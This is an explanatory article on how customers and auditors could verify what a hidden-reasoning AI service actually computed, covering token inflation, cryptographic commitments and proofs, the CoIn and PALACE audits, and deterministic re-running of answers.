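# How users and auditors could verify what a hidden-reasoning model actually computed

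## What a hidden-reasoning model computes and what there is to check

Verifiable inference is the study of how to check, from outside a company, how that company's AI model produced a particular answer. Inference means running a trained model. The problem is worst for reasoning models, which generate pages of reasoning before they answer, because the provider (the company running the model) usually withholds that reasoning or shows only a summary. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the amounts of reasoning and answer text generated by four OpenAI models of the time. The models generated between 25 and 46 units of reasoning for every unit of answer text, so customers paid for all of the text but saw only two to four per cent of it.

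For the rest, the customer has only the provider's claims about which model ran, with what settings, and how much work it did. Methods for testing these claims range from counting audits to cryptographic proofs, and each checks a different part of the computation.

### From prompt to answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes the ordinary step in two formulas. The model first turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then combines the embeddings with the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and produces one list of numbers for each position in the text. The model multiplies the list at the latest position, called the last hidden state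 h, by a further block of weights W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

next-token probabilities = softmax(W · h)

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The provider's software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.70 would select the middle token, which covers the range from 0.67 to 0.91. The software appends the chosen token to the text and starts the next forward pass. The draws come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so reproducing an answer requires the seed as well as the model.

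A reasoning model does the same kind of computation as other language models. It generates its working first and then its answer. In hidden reasoning, the provider's software removes the working before sending the response. Sun and colleagues give several reasons for this practice. Raw working is long and full of false starts, and competitors could use it to copy the model. Concealment also lets developers replace models, prompts and tools without changing the interface, which is convenient for engineering but makes it hard for customers to check what was computed.

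Hidden reasoning still exists as text on the provider's machines, where an auditor with access could read it, but latent reasoning leaves no such text. A language model normally reduces its hidden state h to a single token and takes only that token as its next input. In the latent mode of Coconut, a design that Hao and colleagues propose, the model skips this reduction and takes h itself as the next input. A marker after the question starts the latent mode and a second marker ends it, after which the model writes ordinary text again. Training begins with worked solutions in words and replaces their steps with latent ones in stages, starting from the first step.

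The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on logic puzzles that need up to six steps of search through a network of relations. Accuracy rose as latent steps replaced written ones, and exceeded that of the same model trained to write out its reasoning. Hao and colleagues' analysis suggests that one latent state can hold several candidate next steps at once. These results support the design at small scale but don't show how any commercial model works. Research on the idea continues. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), for example, compares a new system with Coconut and later latent methods.

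A verifier (whoever checks the evidence) may find that the trace, the full record of what the model computed between prompt and answer, consists partly of numbers with no agreed reading in words. Token counts can also fail to show how much computation the model did. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, the middle four of which run in a loop. With 32 loops, an input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before the next token appears. If a provider cut the loops to eight, the input would pass through only 36 layers, but the bill could show the same number of tokens.

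### One request and its weak points

Suppose a developer sends a faulty program to a provider's API, the interface through which software submits requests. The developer names a model and asks for high reasoning effort.

The provider's systems first choose which machine, and so which copy of which model, will handle the request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint that proposes proofs for commercial services, lists the substitutions that would save money at this point. The provider could send the request to a smaller or older model when its servers are busy. It could also run the advertised model with its weights rounded from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks them to a quarter of their size but changes the results. Skipping layers would also save computation, as would passing each token through fewer sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, which normally uses only a few of its many sub-networks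 per token.

Next the software assembles the full input, which combines the developer's text with a hidden system prompt, tool descriptions and the earlier conversation. A reworded system prompt or a shortened history changes the input at this step. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* documents both happening in a shipped product, without any intent to cheat. On 16 April 2026 the company added a system-prompt line that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. It withdrew the line on 20 April, after one of its evaluations showed a 3% drop for two models. Before that, a bug introduced on 26 March deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. Users noticed that the model had become forgetful and repetitive.

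The model then generates its reasoning, and an effort setting influences how long that reasoning is. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, explained the change in an in-product dialog, and reversed it on 7 April after complaints. If a provider lowered the setting without such a dialog, its answers would have the same form as before.

The visible tokens come last. Many services speed up generation by letting a small model draft tokens for the large one to check, and a provider could skip the check. It could also return a stored answer to a similar earlier question, or change tokens after the model has finished. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems at the University of Buenos Aires lists changed tokens among the things a client has no technical way to rule out. An intruder in the provider's systems could alter replies too.

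Song judges that the visible text alone does not reveal these substitutions when they are infrequent. The Anthropic episode makes this plausible. The company had full access to its own systems and was looking for the fault, yet at first it could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Its internal evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems, and it took more than a week to find and confirm the deletion bug. Anthropic also states that the API was unaffected throughout, which may well be right, but API customers had no way to confirm it.

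### Four claims inside one

"Model X produced this answer" combines four claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

- this model ran, meaning that the weights behind the answer are the ones the provider named;
- it ran under these settings, including the hidden prompt, the effort level, the number format and the rule for sampling tokens;
- it did this much computation, both in the number of forward passes and in the work within each pass;
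- its intermediate states are unaltered, so that each one follows from those before it and nobody has inserted, removed or replaced anything on the way to the answer.

The changes to Claude Code's prompt and default effort altered the settings but not the model. A customer can also get less computation than expected when the promised model, running with the promised settings, stops reasoning early. Song explicitly excludes this case from what *FlashProve-Next* protects against. A provider can also pad the reasoning. Sun and colleagues describe a provider that secretly adds an instruction to think in as many steps as possible. The model generates the extra tokens, so the billed count is accurate, and the problem is the hidden instruction.

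Song's system is designed to catch substitutions that save substantial computation, and it is not guaranteed to catch small edits made after a full run. The hardest case for such a system is tampering with a single token. A provider could run the correct model in full and then delete the word "not" from the answer, which would save no computation. A customer worried about overcharging might accept this limit, but one worried about manipulated content should not.

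Song's proof establishes that the provider holds a trace consistent with the committed weights and settings. It does not establish which chip did the arithmetic or when, so even the claim that a model "ran" needs qualification. Song regards this as harmless because building a consistent trace afterwards takes at least as much work as honest inference.

### Who checks, and with what access

The provider sees everything, while a user with only the API sees the request, the visible answer and the usage figures that the provider reports. Sun and colleagues express the resulting incentive as a dishonest provider's extra profit, which is the charge for the reported quantity at the advertised quality minus the cost of the actual quantity at the actual quality. The user can see the charge but not the cost.

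To rerun a model and compare the results, an auditor needs its weights. Song points out that the auditor also needs the sampling seed and the complete input in readable form, including the hidden prompt. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, if the provider supplies the input and seed. For a closed model, the auditor needs the provider's consent or legal powers.

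An auditor without the weights is in much the same position as the user and depends on evidence that the provider supplies. Auditors still do plenty of useful work this way. For example, outside evaluators test models and publish results, though the announcement for *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that those results may no longer be valid if the provider is running a modified version. It adds that developers also want such evidence, to defend against insiders who might tamper with a deployed model.

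Outside audits in the United States have a voluntary basis, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which creates no new regulatory requirements. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are party to it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Under dates set in December, the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but there is no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

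These auditors will have a broader job than checking individual answers. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, describes controls meant to keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, and the auditors will assess whether such controls work. None of the five commitments in Stan's table concerns access to weights or hidden reasoning, so whether an accord auditor will be able to re-run anything seems to depend on what each company agrees to. Any finding about a model's conduct will apply to the deployed service only if the tested model is the one customers get.

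The European Union has binding powers under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate general-purpose models to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lists the access the Commission can demand, including source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. This can extend to all the access the provider's own employees have. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must take into account any contracts with providers over at least the preceding 12 months.

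An expert appointed on those terms could hold the weights and read the reasoning as the model generates it. The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise an evaluator's requests and reserve its best model for them. Switching off logging does not by itself show that the evaluated model is the one answering the public. To establish that, the expert would have to examine the serving infrastructure or obtain evidence supplied with each answer.

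### Commitments, proofs and attestations

Most evidence of that kind begins with a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find two inputs that give the same output, or to recover an unpredictable input from its output.

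A commitment uses a hash to fix a piece of data without revealing it. Suppose a provider wants to commit to a count of 412 reasoning tokens. It picks a random number, say 58, and writes the two together as 41258. Using a toy hash, it squares this number, divides by 9,973 and publishes the remainder, 1005. To open the commitment later, the provider discloses 412 and 58, and the verifier repeats the calculation and gets 1005. If the provider instead claimed 900 tokens with the same random number, the verifier would get 844, which doesn't match the published value.

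The random number, called a salt, stops a verifier from hashing every plausible count until one matches. The toy version is too weak for a real dispute. It has fewer than 10,000 possible outputs, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for SHA-256, so a cheat could soon find another count and salt that give 1005.

A provider can also commit to its model weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system in which the provider publishes a "fingerprint" of its weights and later proves that those weights produced a given reply. However, a commitment only holds the provider to what it put in. Sun and colleagues warn that if a provider pads the reasoning before committing to it, the commitment will cover the padding too.

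A trace can contain millions of values, and a verifier may want to see only a few. A Merkle tree lets the provider reveal those few and show that they belong to the committed trace. The provider hashes each value, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until a single hash, the root, is left. With eight values, this takes three rounds of pairing. To show that the third value belongs to the tree, the provider reveals it and three hashes: that of the fourth value, that of the first pair, and that of the last four values combined. The verifier uses them to recompute the root and compares it with the published one. For a million values, twenty hashes are enough. Song's design commits to the trace this way and hashes each value together with its position and a salt, so that the provider cannot later swap values or move them.

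A provider may not want to show the verifier even a few opened values. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Under Song's definition, the verifier may learn what the API already returns, the commitment to the model, some public upper limits on size and the provider's published service rules. The weights, the number of layers, the hidden prompts and the hidden reasoning must stay secret. Failures must not reveal them either, because if certain hidden values made it impossible to produce a proof, a missing proof would leak information about those values.

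Soundness protects the verifier by ensuring that a false statement passes only with a stated, very small probability. Song's main target is 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one in a trillion, against a provider that may make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. This figure applies to the exact statement being proved, which can be looser than a customer would assume. At Song's default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation and the verifier would still accept.

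Attestation relies on hardware rather than a mathematical proof of the computation. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement about which software is running there, and the verifier can check the signature without the weights. Song objects that the verifier must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust the chip to resist attackers who infer secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use.

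## Checking how much hidden reasoning was done

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge customers for hidden reasoning. In its place, they return a count of the reasoning tokens, offer a summary, and can send an encrypted block that the customer's software returns on the next turn. None of these lets a customer confirm how much reasoning took place. Researchers have proposed two audits to check this, CoIn and PALACE.

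### What providers return

OpenAI and Google both report the number of reasoning tokens in the usage data of each response and bill those tokens as output. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, explains that the price depends on the model's full thoughts, although the API returns only a summary of them. According to *Thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, the billed token count doesn't match the number of tokens a customer can see.

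A customer can use the token count to check the arithmetic of the bill and enforce a ceiling. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers cap the total output of a request, including hidden reasoning. The cap limits the bill, but the customer still cannot recount the tokens used below it. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the customer pays for a response with no answer. OpenAI suggests that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

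Sometimes even the number of reasoning tokens is missing. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of a small Gemini model described responses that all contained an encrypted reasoning block but no such count. The user could tell that the model had reasoned but not how much, so they could not stop at a set budget.

The summary is more useful for debugging than for auditing. Google recommends reading it to find where a model went wrong. OpenAI supplies it only on request, and may require customers to verify their organisation first for its latest models. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, and most recent Claude models return an empty field unless the customer asks for the text. Anthropic says it summarises reasoning to prevent misuse, and some of its models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. A 100-word summary could represent 500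 tokens of reasoning or 50,000, and the customer has no original to compare it with.

The encrypted block lets a model resume its earlier reasoning after waiting for a result from an outside tool, such as a flight database. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes the block as a "save state". Gemini 3 models return an error if a required block is missing, even at the lowest thinking level. OpenAI sends encrypted reasoning to customers who have chosen not to have their responses stored, so the model can continue its reasoning on the next turn without OpenAI keeping a copy. This protects the customer's data as well as OpenAI's secrets.

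Anthropic calls its block a signature. When a customer sends the block back, the API checks that Claude generated the reasoning inside. The API does this check, not the customer, and it protects Anthropic against customers who insert their own reasoning. OpenAI discards returned blocks if the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account. It describes this as a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

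OpenAI's responses can list the reasons for such removals, so a developer can learn that a model has lost its earlier reasoning. Such a report might have helped with the Claude Code bug that deleted reasoning on every turn, if the faulty software had reported the deletion correctly. Other fields need careful reading. For example, if a developer changes the effort level mid-conversation, OpenAI's response still shows the original level.

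Customers can also be charged for the same hidden reasoning more than once. Google charges for returned blocks as input, and recent Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation, where it counts as input on later turns. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun and colleagues call Anthropic's return of the full reasoning in encrypted form a significant advance. This gives the customer a record, but only Anthropic can decrypt it.

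### Token inflation

The same paper defines token inflation as increasing the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. In the naive form, the provider reports more tokens than the model generated. In the adaptive form, it adds easily produced text to the reasoning, such as repeated steps or off-topic passages, so the tokens exist but contribute little.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, cite a benchmark run in which OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They attribute more than 60% of that cost to hidden reasoning, so overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could have added more than $12,000 to the bill.

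Some evidence suggests that real services inflate their output, though it concerns visible text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, devised a test that needs only ordinary API access. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an intervention that encourages a longer answer. A normal service writes much more the second time. A service that already inflates its answers has less room to lengthen them further, so a small average increase over many questions is evidence of inflation.

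The test had an average detection rate of 85.1% on four open-weight models, with a false alarm rate below 2%. Chen and colleagues then tried it on 15 real services and flagged seven. Their definition covers any undisclosed change that lengthens billable output, including one made to improve quality, so a flag does not prove that the provider meant to overcharge. The method also assumes that the customer can see every billed output token and that the provider counts them honestly, and neither assumption is safe for hidden reasoning.

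### CoIn

*CoIn*, short for "counting the invisible" (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proposes an audit that checks hidden tokens without revealing the full text. The audit involves a provider, a user who doubts a bill, and an auditor they both trust.

Suppose the provider bills for 4,096 reasoning tokens. It divides the reasoning into 16 blocks of 256 tokens. It then uses an embedding model chosen by the auditor to convert each token and each whole block into a list of numbers. A token's fingerprint is its own list joined to its block's list. The provider hashes the 4,096 fingerprints, combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, and gives the root to the auditor.

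The user then runs spot checks, starting by default with 30% of the blocks (about five in this example) and picking 10% of the tokens in each at random (about 26). For each chosen token, the provider supplies the fingerprint and the 12 neighbouring hashes the auditor needs to check it against the root. If the provider had merely written a higher number on the bill, it would have no committed fingerprints for the extra tokens.

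A provider could still have filled those positions with worthless text, so CoIn adds a relevance test. Two small neural networks, called matching heads, each compare a pair of embeddings and return a score between 0 and 1. One compares the sampled tokens with the block they came from, and should give a low score to random words. The other compares the block with the final answer, and should give a low score to text on an unrelated subject. For embeddings a and b, the input to a matching head is

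[a; b; a − b; a ⊙ b; cos(a, b)]

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. Sun and colleagues trained the heads on reasoning from open datasets, some of it with filler that they had inserted themselves.

A final component turns the scores into a verdict, either by comparing their averages with a threshold or by using another small network. If the provider passes, the audit ends. Otherwise the user picks another block, repeating until the provider passes or no blocks remain. If the provider never passes, the auditor flags it for inflation, and the user may ask to see the original reasoning. With blocks of 256 tokens, an honest provider exposed 38% of its blocks on average. Since the audit samples a tenth of the tokens in each block, that is about 4% of the text.

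The experiments used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, on medical, programming, mathematical and general questions. CoIn's detection rate reached 94.7%, the figure in the paper's abstract, at an inflation ratio of 3.0. At that ratio there are three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, so a customer would pay for four times as much reasoning as the model had done. For the hardest kind of filler, detection at the same ratio was 84.3%. When the provider had forged only 10% of the tokens, CoIn detected this 40.1% of the time.

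Sun and colleagues reply that a provider has less to gain from low rates of inflation. That's true of a single request, but a 10% increase in the hidden tokens of the o3 run would still have cost about $4,000. Repeated audits would help. If each had an independent 40.1% chance of catching the provider, five audits would catch it at least once about 92% of the time. But repeated audits would also produce more false alarms. The network that compares blocks with answers misclassified about 12% of genuine blocks when tested alone, though the full audit reduces the effect of such mistakes by combining scores and allowing further attempts. To clear its name after a false alarm, an honest provider may have to disclose the reasoning that CoIn was supposed to keep private.

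CoIn requires an auditor that both sides trust to judge fairly and keep material confidential, because the auditor sees the prompt, the answer, the reported counts and the sampled fingerprints. Sun and colleagues examined how much of the hidden text a dishonest auditor could reconstruct in 100 mathematical examples. The reconstructions captured much of the meaning but little of the wording. A company with valuable methods may need to protect that meaning. The auditor also needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider computes the fingerprints and answers every query.

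### PALACE

Wang and colleagues designed PALACE to audit hidden reasoning without needing the provider's help with each request. It estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the visible answer. A hard geometry problem with an intricate solution usually takes more reasoning than a question about a capital city, and a model can learn such patterns from examples.

The provider first releases a set of examples, each containing a prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. The auditor trains a small language model on general questions to predict the number of reasoning tokens, then gives it further training in each subject, such as mathematics or coding. This later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes predictions and receives a reward for each. For a prediction p and a true count t,

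reward = max(0, 1 − |p − t| / t)

If the true count is 2,000 tokens, a prediction of 1,500 earns 0.75, while a prediction of 4,000 or more earns nothing.

During an audit, a separate classifier identifies the subject of the prompt and loads the matching version of the model. The model receives the prompt, the answer and their lengths, reasons about the task's difficulty, and estimates the amount of hidden reasoning. PALACE places a tolerance range around the estimate and flags the request if the provider's count falls too far outside it. Many flags across a set of requests, or a large difference in the total, suggest inflation.

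Wang and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if it is within 33% of the true number. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, they obtained these results:

| Subject | Predictions within 33% | Average error per request | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 87.28% | 17.82% | 6.34% |
| Mathematics | 62.37% | 30.58% | 6.67% |
| Coding | 59.91% | 34.76% | 5.61% |
| Medicine | 59.13% | 34.09% | 13.56% |

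In mathematics, coding and medicine, about four in ten predictions missed the true count by a third or more, though nobody had inflated it. A single flag is therefore weak evidence, and a provider that added 20% to a count would often stay within the tolerance. Some of this error is unavoidable because a model can reason at different lengths each time it runs the same prompt.

The totals were more accurate because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, which could help a customer with thousands of requests. But a much cruder method, a small network given only the lengths of the prompt and answer, did even better on totals. Its average error in mathematics was 87.45%, and its error in the total was only 2.24%. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the overall distribution of lengths in the dataset. A low error in the total may therefore depend on the customer's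 requests resembling the training examples.

The tests used DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. Both models' reasoning is public, so the true counts were available. For a closed model, PALACE would depend on examples from the provider under audit. Wang and colleagues require these examples to be verifiable and to come entirely from the provider's own models, but a customer would still need a way to confirm that.

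CoIn and PALACE both rely on evidence that the provider controls. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that this control lets a provider pass either audit without having generated the tokens it reports. The published detection rates are best read as applying only to the kinds of inflation tested in each experiment.

### From tokens to operations

If a customer had a reliable token count, a common rule of thumb would convert it into computation by counting two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, because the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token, and in a mixture-of-experts model they are only a small part of the total.

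operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

A model with 17 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 17 billion × 10,000, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴, operations to generate 10,000 hidden tokens. If the provider had instead used a model with 3 billion active parameters, the bill would show the same number of tokens, but generating them would have taken about 6 × 10¹³ operations, less than a fifth as many. Providers of closed models seldom publish the number of active parameters, so most customers can't do this calculation for the service they use.

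The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. In a standard design, attention adds roughly 4 × layers × width operations for every earlier token, where width is the length of the list of numbers at each position. With 50 layers and a width of 5,000, that is a million operations per earlier token. In a run of 10,000 tokens, each token has on average 5,000 tokens before it, so attention adds about 5 billion operations to the 34 billion for the weights. After 100,000 tokens, attention would add about 100 billion operations for each later token, more than the weights require. Some models use forms of attention that need fewer operations, which is one reason to treat the estimate as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

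The estimate fails for latent reasoning, because the rule assumes that the model uses each active weight once per token. With 32 loops, an input to the looped model built by Geiping and colleagues passes through about 16 times as many layers as the rule assumes, and with eight loops, 4.5 times as many. A customer would need to know the number of loops for every token. In Coconut, the design by Hao and colleagues that feeds hidden states back into the model, a latent step is a complete forward pass that generates no token. A provider could report the number of latent steps, but CoIn in its present form could not check that number, because it compares pieces of text.

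### Correct results and effort

A cryptographic proof that a result is correct doesn't necessarily show how much work the provider did to get it. For example, it is easy to check that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, but the correct answer doesn't reveal whether someone made 99 additions or used the formula 100 × 101 / 2.

A typical proof of inference establishes that a declared model design, with weights matching the provider's commitment, gives the stated output for the stated input, but not how many operations the provider performed to find that output. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can give a valid proof of this kind while doing much less computation than the declared model size implies.

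Soundness still holds in such a case because the statement the verifier accepted is true, but that statement does not establish how much work was done. A proof that covers the hidden reasoning can tie a token count to a committed model, and hardware can record computation, but each kind of evidence requires a separate argument that it reflects the effort actually spent.

### Three quantities on one bill

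Tokens billed, computation performed and useful reasoning can all differ, and they are hard to tell apart from outside, as *thinkingLevel* (2026), a developer's complaint on another Google forum, shows. The developer reports making 391 calls to a Gemini model over two days in June, with the thinking level set to low. The tasks included finding web addresses, classifying companies and extracting data. Google's usage figures showed 50,748 answer tokens and 2,694,099 reasoning tokens, or about 53 reasoning tokens for each answer token. Forty of the calls used more than 10,000 reasoning tokens each.

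The developer can't tell from the usage figures whether the model generated all those tokens or the count was inflated. If the model did generate them, much of the reasoning was probably unnecessary for such simple tasks. If the count was inflated, the developer was charged for computation that never happened.

Usefulness is the hardest of the three to define. An abandoned approach may have helped the model rule out a mistake even if it contributed nothing to the wording of the answer. In the CoIn experiments, Sun and colleagues gave a large language model the text of genuine blocks that their relevance test had wrongly rejected, and it rejected 36.7% of them too. They conclude that some real reasoning may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. A relevance test can therefore reject genuine reasoning that strays from the subject, and it can also accept filler that stays on topic.

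A customer can test whether paying for more reasoning improves the results by running the same tasks at different effort levels and comparing the answers. This works even if the customer never sees the reasoning or learns how many tokens the model actually generated. OpenAI gives similar advice about its second-highest effort setting, which it recommends only when a customer's own tests show a clear benefit.

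## Re-running a sample of answers

An auditor who has a model's weights can check the hidden reasoning directly by running the model again on the same input and comparing the reasoning and answer with what the provider recorded. This can reveal that the provider used a different model or different settings, or that someone altered the text afterwards. But two runs of the same model often differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the auditor has to tell harmless differences from those that indicate a problem.

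### The procedure

For each request, the provider first records everything that determines the answer: the complete input (with the hidden system prompt and the earlier conversation), the model version, the number format, the sampling settings and the seed. It must also record every token the model generated, including the hidden reasoning.

The provider then commits to the record, for instance by publishing the root of a Merkle tree, before it learns which answers the auditor will check. If it knew which ones, it could run the promised model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. The auditor also needs to compare some of the recorded answers with customers' own copies, because the provider could otherwise keep a separate set of records for audits.

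Next, the auditor picks answers at random and feeds them to a trusted copy of the model. This takes much less time than generating them did. A model needs about 4,000 forward passes, one after another, to generate 4,000 tokens. The auditor already has all 4,000, so a single pass gives the model's scores at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that throughput is usually three to five times higher than in generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model partly on computers its developers did not control, reports audits up to 100 times faster than generation.

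Feeding in the recorded text also keeps an early mismatch from affecting later comparisons. Even if the auditor's copy would have chosen a different 50th token, it still receives the provider's 50th token before it scores the 51st.

### How many answers to check

If a fraction p of all answers is wrong and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is

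1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of answers are wrong and the auditor checks 300. The chance of finding at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Checking 300 answers works about as well for a service that has produced 100 million answers as for one that has produced 100,000. If each answer has 10,000 tokens, the auditor processes 3 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text with modern models costs a few dollars per million tokens, so an audit of this size is cheap.

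Rarer cheating takes more checks to find. If 0.1% of answers are wrong, 300 checks find one only 26% of the time, and the auditor needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. If one answer in a million is altered, the auditor needs about 3 million. Random checks therefore work well against a provider that routinely cuts costs, but poorly against tampering aimed at a single customer, who would do better to ask for an audit of the suspicious answer itself.

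The threat of a check can also deter cheating. In the INTELLECT-2 project, contributors did not know which batches of work the auditors would check. They earned rewards for valid batches and were penalized for invalid ones.

All these figures assume the comparison never makes a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, an honest provider would have the same 95% chance of being flagged at least once in 300 checks.

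### Why honest re-runs differ

AI chips store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a chip kept three. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A forward pass contains a huge number of such sums, and software can do the additions in different orders.

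*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines, shows that batching is the main cause of the varying results. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many there are, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. Many engineers had instead blamed the parts of a chip finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines multiplied the same row of numbers by the same table, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and got different results. Repeating either calculation gave exactly the same result.

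To measure this effect, Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so the model always took the highest-scoring token. The runs still produced 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". A rounding difference changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, but the text after that token can then differ too.

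Chips and software add further variation, because different chip generations and different versions of the same software do the arithmetic differently. Karvonen and colleagues note another source in mixture-of-experts models, where the other requests in a batch can affect which sub-networks process a token.

Differences between re-runs are not truly random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, software, number format and division of the model between chips all stayed the same, but changing the batch size usually changed the results. This suggests a provider could keep its fast software and also record the batch conditions, so that an auditor with matching equipment could recreate them.

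### Making serving deterministic

The alternative is to remove the dependence on the batch. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention was the hardest operation to rewrite. Ordinary software splits the earlier tokens into as many parts as will keep the chip busy, and that number depends on the load. The new kernel fixes the size of each part, so 1,000 earlier tokens are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

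Thinking Machines measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 short requests on one chip. The ordinary software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with better attention code took 42, or 61.5% longer than normal. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the code, and others soon improved on it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a widely used serving program. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the overhead of its deterministic kernels as minimal. *Detent* (2026) reports near-normal speed when the choice between kernels is also made independent of the batch. The early figures are therefore a poor guide to the present slowdown, although it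 might be different for a closed service with its own chips and software.

A system called LLM-42 makes only some answers deterministic. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), it generates text in the usual fast way, checks it against a reproducible calculation, and redoes any part that differs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that the overhead grows with the share of traffic that must be deterministic. With random audits, the provider would avoid little of this overhead. It must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick, so it would have to make every answer that might be picked deterministic.

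Deterministic kernels guarantee the same result only on the same kind of chip with the same software. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends this to different chips with a library that keeps the order of additions the same. The library slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and a Llama model with one billion parameters by about 60%.

Arun and colleagues use this library for refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same task to two providers. If the providers return different results, at least one of them is wrong, and a referee with little computing power can find out which. Each provider sends the referee hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed run, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. Both providers agree on the inputs to that operation, so the referee recomputes only that operation and rejects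 whichever provider got it wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the whole model. The client pays for at least two full runs, and the method fails if both providers return the same wrong result. Both providers also need the weights, so the method suits open-weight models better than a closed model that only one company runs.

### Fingerprints of hidden states

Exact matches are hard to get when providers use a mixture of chips and software. Several methods instead measure how much honest runs differ and flag only larger differences.

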